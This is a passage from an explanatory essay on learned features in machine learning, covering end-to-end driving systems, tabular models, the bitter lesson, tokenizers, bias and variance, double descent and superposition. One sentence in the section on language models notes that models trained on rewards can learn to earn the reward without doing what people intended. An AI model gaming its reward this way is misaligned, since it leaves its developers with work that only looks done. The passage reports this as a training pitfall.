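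The main objection to end-to-end driving is also that it is hard to debug. If a car with a modular system runs a red light, engineers can check whether the perception module reported red or green, which tells them whether to repair perception or planning. An end-to-end network need not contain any number that means "the light is red". Kapse says that errors in such systems are often difficult to trace, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) names simpler debugging as an advantage of modules. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which proposes a way to explain end-to-end driving systems in terms of human concepts, says the field still lacks general methods for describing how they fail.

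Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, now combines the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that backpropagation runs through the whole model during training and that the components exchange learned features. The model also has to output objects and road layouts in a form that other software can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* treats this as evidence that Waymo's and Tesla's cars both run on models trained end to end.

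Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects the "modular spaghetti" of the company's early years in favour of fewer, larger models, but warns that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". Waymo therefore uses a separate layer to check every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, because of its long head start.

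Waymo's checks are more useful for stopping a bad decision than for explaining it. The planner receives learned features as well as a list of objects, so a correct list doesn't prove that the planner relied on it. The checking layer is also partly an AI system.

The safety records aren't enough to determine which design is better. Waymo claims more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, by Boshouwers, reports an analysis that found nine collisions in about 500,000 miles between June and November 2025, even with safety monitors in the cars. That is about one per 55,000 miles, compared with an estimated one per 200,000 for human drivers.

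Because there were only nine collisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 30,000 miles to one per 120,000. The Waymo figure also covers only serious injuries, while the Tesla figure covers every reported collision. Waymo has lidar, radar, detailed maps and many more years of testing, whereas Tesla relies on cameras, so even if Waymo's cars are much safer, its more modular design may not be the reason.

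The number of miles driven is also weak evidence of safety. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October 2026, while Waymo still drove seven times as many per week nationally.

### Tables of data

Neural networks have had the most trouble with ordinary tables, such as a bank's records with one row per customer and columns for income, age and debt. The usual alternative is an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree splits the examples at a threshold, such as an income of 30,000, splits each group again, and predicts the average outcome of the group where an example ends up. Gradient boosting builds the ensemble one tree at a time, training each on the errors that remain. If the first tree predicts 200 for a house that sold for 230, the next tree is trained to predict the remaining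 30.

Decision trees also learn features, because the data determine the thresholds and their combinations, but they don't need backpropagation. They have their own trouble with XOR, since the usual method chooses the split that reduces the error most, and on XOR no first split reduces it.

*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) reports that large comparisons have consistently ranked tree ensembles as the best general-purpose method for data in tables, although networks sometimes won when researchers tuned both equally carefully. In a more recent comparison, *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that boosted trees were still strong, but that deep networks had caught up when they had more computing time and researchers combined several versions of each network. Combining different kinds of model worked best.

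On smaller datasets, Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models did especially well. TabPFN, a leading example, is a network trained on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing values without changing its weights. Like the ImageNet features that Chatfield and colleagues reused, its features come from data outside the task.

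The choice of datasets can easily change which model performs best. *OmniTabBench* (2026) brings together 3,030 datasets, which it describes as 60 to 375 times as many as most benchmarks have. That implies most benchmarks have about 8 to 50. *TopBench* (2026) summarises other recent comparisons as showing that no single family of models is best across all real datasets.

Networks probably have less of an advantage on tabular data because people chose the columns before training, as in the tests of recursive feature machines. The features can therefore be meaningful even when the model is hard to follow. For example, if an ensemble has 1,000 trees and each tree has 30 final groups, there are 30,000 groups in total. A person can read any one of the ensemble's rules but can't keep track of them all.

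### The bitter lesson

Sutton's essay draws a general conclusion from chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge often makes the additional computation harder to use. Eventually the hand-built approach stops improving, and methods that rely on search or learning overtake it. Sutton calls this lesson bitter because researchers have to watch a less human approach succeed.

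The history of Stockfish supports him. The developers tried to find a use for decades of expert knowledge alongside a learned evaluation, and failed.

Some of Sutton's other examples are weaker evidence for learned features. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won through massive search, and Sutton says that learning played little part in it. Hidden Markov models were the general method that beat systems built on human knowledge in the 1970s, but forty years later they had become the part of speech recognizers that contained human assumptions. So the lesson is a poor guide to how much knowledge to build in today, even if it is right about the long run.

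He also chose his cases with hindsight, and a fifth case, tabular data, would have fit his argument poorly in 2019. Neural networks have since caught up there, partly by using more computation, as he would have predicted.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity has moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. People designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this from scratch would take far more computation. Brooks thinks researchers should compare the total cost of each solution, including the human work behind it. Sutton mentions that vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but he treats this as a small remainder. Such human design matters a good deal in practice, since much of the drop in ImageNet error after 2012 came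 from better network designs.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the historical pattern but asks which problems it applies to. Search and learning work on certain kinds of problems, and nobody has defined which kinds.

Sutton also believes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries rather than systems that "contain what we have discovered". If he is right, a capable network will not have a short, readable list of features. But his evidence shows which methods performed best, and he did not examine what the successful networks had learned.

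### What people still design in language models

A language model learns its features end to end, but people still choose its architecture, including the number of layers and the attention mechanism, which determines how information moves between positions in the text. They also choose the initial training task, usually predicting the next piece of text.

Data selection is another large part of the work. Engineers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and decide how much code, mathematics and text in each language to include. These choices affect which features are useful to learn. For example, a feature for matching brackets is not useful to a model trained without any computer code.

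After this first stage, engineers usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, and the model can learn features that earn the reward without doing what that person wanted. Similarly, the network for detecting lipstick learned to match its labels by relying on people's eyes.

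The tokenizer is the part of a language model most like an old-fashioned descriptor pipeline. It divides text into pieces called tokens before the text reaches the network. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. In "banana bandana", "an" occurs four times and "na" three times, so the first merge creates the token "an". Engineers choose the number of merges and fix the resulting set of tokens before training the model.

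A tokenizer's merges depend on frequency, not on the model's loss, so the gradient can't change the way it splits text, even if that makes arithmetic or spelling harder. The network receives a common word as a single number and has to learn indirectly which letters the word contains.

Engineers can avoid tokenizers by giving the network raw bytes, but this takes much more computation. An English token averages about four characters, which makes the input about four times as long. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so the number of comparisons grows about sixteenfold.

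Recent designs group the bytes inside the model to reduce this computation. The Byte Latent Transformer, which researchers at Meta presented in 2024, uses a small separate model to estimate how hard each next byte is to predict, and starts a new group where the difficulty is high. The grouping depends on the data but is not learned from the main model's loss.

H-Net, a 2025 design by Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu, learns the boundaries between groups together with the rest of the network. A boundary is either present or absent, so it has no useful slope. Rosenblatt had the same problem with his all-or-nothing units. H-Net gives each possible boundary a probability and smooths the result so that a gradient can pass through. Its designers still choose how long the groups should be on average.

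## Low bias, variance and the assumptions that remain

Researchers often call neural networks low-bias models, meaning that their predictions, averaged over possible training sets, can come close to almost any target function. A low-bias model can still be badly wrong after training on one particular dataset, because its predictions may change a lot from one dataset to another. Statisticians call this second source of error variance, and separating it from bias shows which assumptions a network avoids and which it still makes.

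### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the correct value for an input x is f(x), and each measured label y equals f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². If someone trains the same kind of model on many different training sets, its prediction f̂(x) will vary. Its expected squared error on a new label is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

The first term is the squared statistical bias, where bias is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, and the third is noise that no model can predict.

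Suppose the correct value is 2 and the training set is a single measurement of it, with noise variance 4. If the model predicts the measurement times a constant c, its average prediction is 2c and the variance of its predictions is 4c².

| c | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 6.5 |
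| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The unbiased model, with c = 1, does no better than a model that ignores the measurement and always predicts 0.

More data usually reduces variance, but it can't remove bias that comes from the form of the model. If all four XOR inputs are equally common, the best linear prediction is 0 everywhere. The labels are +1 and −1, so the squared bias stays at 1 however many examples there are. A network with two hidden units doesn't have this limit.

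However, statistical bias depends on the functions that training finds, not just on those the network can represent. In the sparse parity problem, gradient descent with too few examples learns nothing about the right product. The trained network's predictions for new inputs average about 0 over many training sets, so the squared bias is close to 1, even though some choice of weights would compute the product correctly.

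Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish restrictions, which rule functions out, from preferences, which only rank them. (The constant that each unit adds to its inputs, which engineers also call a bias, is unrelated.)

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a polynomial with many terms and a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the weight wⱼ of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. Both y = x and y = x¹⁰ pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). If γ is 2, the penalty is 2 for y = x and 1,024 for y = x¹⁰, so it strongly favors y = x. The model can still use higher powers of x if they are needed to fit the data. It has a strong inductive bias, but its statistical bias can become very small as the data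 accumulate.

Wilson compared a degree-15 polynomial penalized in this way with an unpenalized one and with a degree-2 polynomial, on three problems and many training set sizes. The penalized polynomial matched or outperformed the others in every case.

### Two cultures

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his profession. People in one assume a probability model for how the data arose and use the data to estimate its parameters. People in the other treat that process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on assumed models, because if the model is wrong, their conclusions are about the model rather than the process that produced the data.

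Suppose a program has to tell two equally common classes apart using one number, x. In class A, x is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and in class B it is normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 4. A statistician who assumes that the variances are equal will, with plenty of data, estimate a shared variance of 2.5. For x = 5, the resulting model gives odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of class A. The true odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of class B, because the wider class produces extreme values much more often. More data won't correct this error, because it comes from the assumption of equal variances.

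A network doesn't assume bell curves, so it can learn that class A becomes less likely again when x is large. But among 1,000 training examples, on average fewer than one will have x above 5, so the network's answer in that range depends mostly on how it extrapolates from the other examples. A statistician who assumed bell curves with separate variances would get nearly the right answer, because every example helps estimate the four parameters. Assuming a distribution therefore reduces variance if the assumption is correct, but adds bias if it is wrong.

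Sterkenburg and colleagues note that people typically use machine learning when they know too little to make strong assumptions. For example, nobody can write down the distribution of photographs of dogs.

Breiman accepted that accurate models could be hard to interpret. He developed random forests, which don't use backpropagation, and gave them top marks for prediction and an F for interpretability.

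### Universal approximation

The usual mathematical argument that networks have low bias is the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) traces such results to Cybenko in 1989.

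With one input, this works because a steep sigmoidal unit is almost a step, so a sum of such units can form a staircase. If its slope stays between -1 and 1, the function changes by at most 0.01 over a hundredth of the interval from 0 to 1. A staircase of 100 steps can therefore stay within about 0.01 of the function.

The theorem gives no upper bound on the number of units needed, though Barron's theorem does for some functions. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights, that a finite training set will identify the function, or that the network will be accurate outside the region. Universal approximation isn't unique to neural networks. Polynomials have the same property, and Wilson points out that kernel methods can have it with fixed features.

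Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for finite training sets. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n different examples with d inputs each. It works as follows:

1. The network uses d weights to combine each example's inputs into a single number, chosen so that no two examples get the same one. This puts the examples in order.
2. Each of the n hidden units has its own threshold. The first unit is active on every example, the second on all except the lowest, the third on all except the lowest two, and so on.
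3. The first output weight fits the lowest example. Each further weight fits the next example without affecting the earlier ones.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each. By this method, 103,072 parameters are enough to memorise any labels for them.

### The random-label experiment

In 1992, Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat expected that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units", as *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) quotes them. By this reasoning, a network with far more parameters than training examples should predict badly.

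Zhang and colleagues showed how flexible modern networks are. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with a random label for every image. The table shows the results without weight decay or randomly cropped copies of the images.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% |
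| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three ordinary layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% |
| One ordinary layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% |

With true labels, every network in the table fitted the training images perfectly. Random labels had no relation to the images, so test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels used the same settings and took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

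These results undermined the standard explanation of why trained models work on new data. In classical learning theory, a model's training error is a reliable guide to its test error if the model comes from a sufficiently limited set of functions. Rademacher complexity, one measure of the set's size, is how well its functions can fit random labels. If the functions can fit random labels perfectly, the theory guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%.

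Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the same training procedure, gradient descent, also reached functions that fitted random labels, so the functions it can reach don't form a simple set. This counts against the possible reply that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can represent.

Techniques that discourage overfitting don't explain the results either. They helped, but the small Inception network was already fairly accurate without them. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with neither random cropping nor weight decay, 89.05% with both, and 89.31% with cropping alone.

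### Variance in wide networks

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* measured bias and variance directly. It trained 50 networks with one hidden layer at each width, using different training sets, and compared their predictions. Bias and variance both fell as the networks became wider, even with a small sample of handwritten digits.

The variance had two sources, the choice of training examples and the random starting weights. To separate them, the researchers trained 100 networks at each width, using ten random seeds for each source. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) plots 100 networks trained on a simple task, learning a sine wave, at each of three widths (15, 1,000 and 10,000 units). The curves become more alike as width increases.

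*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reconciles this with the 1992 results. In its experiments on image datasets, bias fell steadily as networks got wider, while variance rose and then fell. Geman and colleagues could therefore have been right about the networks they studied, if those networks were narrower than the width at which variance peaks.

When variance rises and then falls as a network gets wider, its effect on the total error depends on how high it peaks. Suppose the squared bias at four increasing widths is 10, 4, 2 and 1. If the variance is 1, 2, 3 and 1, the total is 11, 6, 5 and 2, so the error falls throughout. If the variance is 1, 2, 8 and 1, the total is 11, 6, 10 and 2, so the error falls, rises and falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

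The peak usually comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. A linear model with 100 training examples shows why. Its inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the noise in the labels has a variance of 1. When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. The table shows how much the label noise adds to the variance of its predictions.

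| Number of inputs | Variance from label noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With d inputs and n examples, this variance is d/(n − d − 1) below the threshold and n/(d − n − 1) above it, though neither formula applies right at the threshold. Near the threshold, the training data leave almost no freedom in the weights, and some combinations of inputs barely vary in the training set. Fitting noise along those combinations requires very large weights. With many more inputs than examples, the model can fit the same noise through small changes to many weights.

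Lower variance alone doesn't make the larger model accurate. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, the smallest solution recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight, so its bias is large. Just past the threshold, where the variance falls steeply, even useless extra features can reduce the total error, but adding more and more of them pushes every prediction towards zero. In Wilson's linear demonstration of double descent, the extra features are useful because each one is the correct answer plus independent noise, and using more of them lets the model average out the noise.

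Belkin and colleagues made double descent widely known in 2019, when they reported it for neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. Wilson traces it back at least to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work that found curves with any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learner's inductive biases.

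Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an objection by Curth and colleagues, who measured model size by the effective number of parameters instead of a simple count. The second descent then disappeared for several methods, leaving the classical U-shaped curve. Their analysis didn't cover deep networks.

Wilson considers the word "trade-off" misleading, because a model can have both low bias and low variance. For example, an ensemble that averages ten models with independent errors has a tenth of the variance of a single model and the same bias. In practice the models share some of their errors, so the variance falls by less.

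### Whether any of this is special to networks

Wilson argues that none of these effects is unique to neural networks. His penalized degree-150 polynomial gives sensible curves for structured data but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of the kernel method, reproduces the results of another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random. The Gaussian process fitted every training label, and its test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew.

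He also argues that an old theorem explains the effects. Before seeing the data, someone gives each possible model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For models whose errors count as 0 or 1, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model at once:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Test error here means the expected error on new data. If the model can be described in C bits, P(h) can be roughly 2⁻ᶜ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. At 1,000 bits, the gap is at most about 8 points.

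Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the allowed gap exceeds 100 percentage points. The theorem correctly gives no guarantee for memorised random labels, but it can give one when the same network learns a compressible function from real labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that appeal to simplicity. They know of no theorem showing that a model generalizes well because it is simple in itself. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and nothing in the learning problem determines which language to use.

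The two positions seem to me compatible. The theorem would still hold if someone gave the highest prior weights to a short list of very complicated functions. It works because only a few functions can have large weights, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. It gives a guarantee for compressible networks only when they also fit the data. It doesn't explain why functions that are short in our usual languages fit photographs and text so well.

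Wilson agrees that networks are distinctive in other ways, representation learning first among them. For example, a network that predicts the angle of a face can learn to treat faces at similar angles as similar, even if their pixels differ greatly. It can then make accurate predictions for angles far from any in the training set. He adds that some kernel methods also learn their similarity score.

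### What one step of feature learning does

All the networks in the random-label and width experiments could learn features, so those experiments don't show how feature learning itself affects bias and variance. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) isolate this effect by comparing a network's features before and after one gradient step. Their network has many layers but no nonlinear functions, and they study it in the limit of infinite width.

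Ridge regression fits the output from the features of one layer, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The penalty shrinks some parts of the prediction more than others. For a pattern with eigenvalue s in the inputs' similarity matrix, ridge keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the fit. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of the fit to a pattern with s = 9 and 50% of the fit to one with s = 1.

Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that switching to the learned features multiplies every ridge prediction by the same number, which is at least 1. If the number were 1.1, the prediction would retain 99% of the strong pattern and 55% of the weak one. Without ridge, the number is exactly 1, so the learned features don't change the predictions.

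The effect grows with the learning rate η and with depth. The gradient step changes the similarity matrix of layer ℓ in proportion to η²ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6. For a fixed learning rate, the tenth layer's matrix changes 385 times as much as the first layer's.

With a small ridge penalty, the learned features give lower bias and higher variance than the original ones. Raising c has the same effect in the single-measurement example. Increasing c from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the squared bias by 1.25 and adds 0.75 to the variance, so the error falls from 6.5 to 6. Increasing c further to 0.75 raises the error back to 6.5.

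To find out when the exchange is worthwhile, Bhandarkar and Hanin assume that the target is linear and that the inputs vary more along one direction than along the others. The variance is 1 + γ in that direction and 1 elsewhere. The cosine of the angle between that direction and the target's direction is ρ, the label noise has variance σ², and ψ is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. For ψ between 0 and 1, they prove that feature learning can beat the best ridge model on the original features if

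(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³)

With 1,000 examples, 5,000 inputs, γ = 10 and σ² = 1, the condition holds when ρ is between about 0.36 and 0.69. With γ = 1, the lower limit on ρ²/σ² is 1.125, which is impossible to meet at this noise level because ρ² can't exceed 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so feature learning may also help outside this range.

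Feature learning has no advantage if the inputs vary equally in all directions or if the strong direction is unrelated to the target. In these cases, with noisy labels, the best model uses the original features and a penalty of λ = σ². A gradient step can partly correct for a penalty that is too large, but it can't improve the model when the penalty is already σ².

Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels catch up with networks when the inputs already vary most in the useful directions. Their finding appears to conflict with the result above because their targets were nonlinear. A kernel needs very many examples to fit such targets unless the useful directions stand out. In the linear case, finding the direction doesn't let the model fit any new functions, and one gradient step only changes how much ridge shrinks the prediction.

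For the same reason, the reduction in bias that Bhandarkar and Hanin found is different from a nonlinear network's ability to represent XOR. They note that Ba and colleagues did find a benefit from one gradient step in nonlinear networks, even when the inputs varied equally in all directions.

### The assumptions that remain

No learner can generalize without assumptions. Three binary inputs give eight possible cases. Suppose the training set labels six of them. Four functions fit all six labels, one for each way of labelling the other two. For each unseen case, two of these functions give +1 and two give −1. If all four are equally likely, every learner will be right on half the unseen cases on average. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem.

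Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must depend on structure that real datasets share. Many images and sounds, for example, have similar frequency spectra and patterns at several scales. Word frequencies in many languages follow similar power laws. Researchers often model images and text as hierarchies of parts.

The architecture contains some of the assumptions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a small Inception network and a network with three ordinary layers had similar numbers of parameters, and both fitted the true training labels perfectly. On test images, the Inception network was 85.75% accurate and the other network 52.39%. The difference must come from how they treat images outside the training set. The Inception network uses convolution, which treats every position in a picture alike and suits photographs well.

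With enough data, a network can learn some of this for itself. Simon and colleagues report that transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of images, match convolutional networks when both get the same computation, data and training methods. According to Wilson, a trained vision transformer can even respond more consistently to shifted images than a convolutional network does.

The optimizer can also favour some solutions over others. Suppose a linear model is trained on one example, with inputs of 1 and 2 and a label of 5. Weights of (5, 0) and (1, 2) both fit perfectly. If the weights start at zero, every gradient step adds a multiple of (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2). Of all the solutions that fit perfectly, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, 5 compared with 25 for (5, 0). Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar effect in deep networks.

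Wilson doubts that the optimizer matters much for deep networks. He cites experiments in which researchers chose random weights until they found some with a low loss. These networks did about as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent. He infers that, of the weights that fit the data, far more generalize well than don't. If he is right, the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the network's architecture and size.

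Whatever its source, a large network's preference for certain functions is harder to examine than the independence assumption in naive Bayes. Anyone can write that assumption in one line and check whether "prize" and "winner" occur independently in spam. Nobody has stated as clearly which functions a large network tends to learn, and we can't infer them from the number of parameters. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which they can produce every pattern of positive and negative signs as α varies.

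The last assumption is that new data will resemble the training data. Learning theory usually treats all examples as independent draws from one distribution, and test sets normally come from the same source as the training set. The network that learned to tell aeroplanes from trucks by a coloured star did well in testing because the test pictures had the same stars. The stars would not help it with ordinary photographs, which don't have them.

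## Why learned features are hard to read

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so training doesn't favour hidden units that a person could name, though the family-tree network learned several such units. Researchers have found more specific obstacles to reading a trained network, some of which would be easier to remove than others.

### Different weights, same function

Suppose a hidden layer has two linear units, one for "furry" and one for "red", and a certain photograph gives them the values 3 and 1. Rotating these values by 45 degrees gives (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83. If the next layer's weights include the opposite rotation, they recover the 3 and the 1, so the network's output is the same for every photograph even though each unit now mixes furriness with redness.

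In general, if the network computes y = W₂W₁x and O is a rotation, then

(W₂Oᵀ)(OW₁) = W₂W₁

because OᵀO leaves every vector unchanged. The loss is therefore the same for every rotation. Plain gradient descent has no preference either. Two networks that start as rotated copies of each other remain rotated copies throughout training. If the random starting weights favour no direction, all rotations are equally likely at the end. (Optimizers that scale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, break this symmetry.)

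*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of layers like this. One is a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word. The other is the residual stream of a language model, the running total to which each layer adds its output. We have no reason to expect any single number in such a list to mean anything, although some directions in the space may.

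A ReLU prevents a layer's values from being rotated freely, because rotating them before the ReLU and back afterward can change the result. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Two smaller changes to the weights still leave the network's output unchanged, and *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) derives both from the activation function. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units along with their weights makes no difference. Because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for any positive α, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α also leaves the output unchanged. In the two-weight network from the section on backpropagation, the weights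 0.5 and 2 compute the same function as 1 and 1, or as 0.1 and 10. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d free scale factors for a layer of d units. For 512 units, the number of orderings has 1,167 digits.

These freedoms do less harm than rotation because they don't mix units. A unit that detects glasses still detects glasses after being moved or rescaled. But rescaling makes the sizes of weights misleading. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the general point that if a quantity changes while the function stays the same, it is a property of the chosen weights, not of the learned function. Weight decay removes most of the freedom to rescale because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 4.25 for weights of 0.5 and 2 but only 2 for weights of 1 and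 1.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites researchers who reverse-engineered the weights of certain ReLU networks, up to the order and scale of the hidden units. For those networks, the function mostly determines the features. However, the training data determine the function only at the training examples. The two XOR networks in the first section give the same four answers with different hidden units, and they compute different functions between those four points. Much of the arbitrariness in a ReLU network's features therefore comes from the many functions that fit the same data.

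### More features than units

A distributed representation spreads information over many units. Elhage and colleagues point out that the term covers two different things, and illustrate this with an example from neuroscience. Suppose a network has to represent four shapes in four colours, or 16 items. It could use 16 units, one for each item, such as "red triangle". A distributed representation could instead use four units for shape and four for colour, which is more compact and just as easy to read. Another could use only four on-off units, since 2⁴ = 16, but each unit would then be on for eight items that may have nothing in common.

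Superposition is the storing of more features than there are units, as overlapping directions. Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 responds to two, so neither unit has a simple meaning.

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the values of the two units by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If only A is active, with strength 1, the units hold (1, 0) and the three sums are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), which are the exact strengths of A, B and C. The layer also recovers B or C exactly when only one of them is active.

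Two active features interfere with each other. If A and B both have strength 1, the sums are (0.5, 0.5, −1), so each registers at half its strength. If B has a strength of only 0.4, its sum is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so B doesn't register at all, and A registers at 0.8. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel and both units are at 0.

Whether superposition reduces the loss depends on how often this happens. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network that gave A and B one unit each and always output p for C would have an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle makes errors only when two or three features are active, and its expected squared error is 1.5p²(1 + p).

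| Probability that a feature is active | Error with one unit each for A and B | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

The triangle has the lower error whenever each feature is active less than a third of the time. At 1%, its error is about 65 times smaller. A loss that measures only accuracy is therefore lower for the arrangement that is harder to read. Many features of real data are rarer than this. Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

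A layer of m units can have at most m directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with m. The next layer can recover far fewer features than that. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing mostly-zero signals from few measurements. Leaving out a constant factor, the result limits the number of recoverable features per unit to 1/(p ln(1/p)), where p is the fraction of the time that each feature is active. This limit is about 4 when p is 10% and about 145 when p is 0.1%.

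### Superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with a larger weight on more important features. Because the researchers had made the features, they could check where each one ended up.

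When all 20 features were always active, the network used its five hidden units to store the five most important ones at right angles to each other and discarded the other 15. When the features were active less often, it also stored less important ones, at first in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the features were very rarely active, every stored feature shared dimensions with others.

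A network without the final ReLU always stored just five features, no matter how rare the features were. In the triangle example, each unwanted reading of −0.5 would add 0.25 to this network's squared error. The ReLU sets these readings to zero, so they add no error.

The arrangements were often neat geometric shapes. With five features and two hidden units, the network stored two opposite pairs when each feature was zero 80% of the time, and a regular pentagon when each was zero 90% of the time. The best arrangement changed abruptly as the features became rarer, just as it does at p = ⅓ in the example above. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neatness was partly specific to their toy model.

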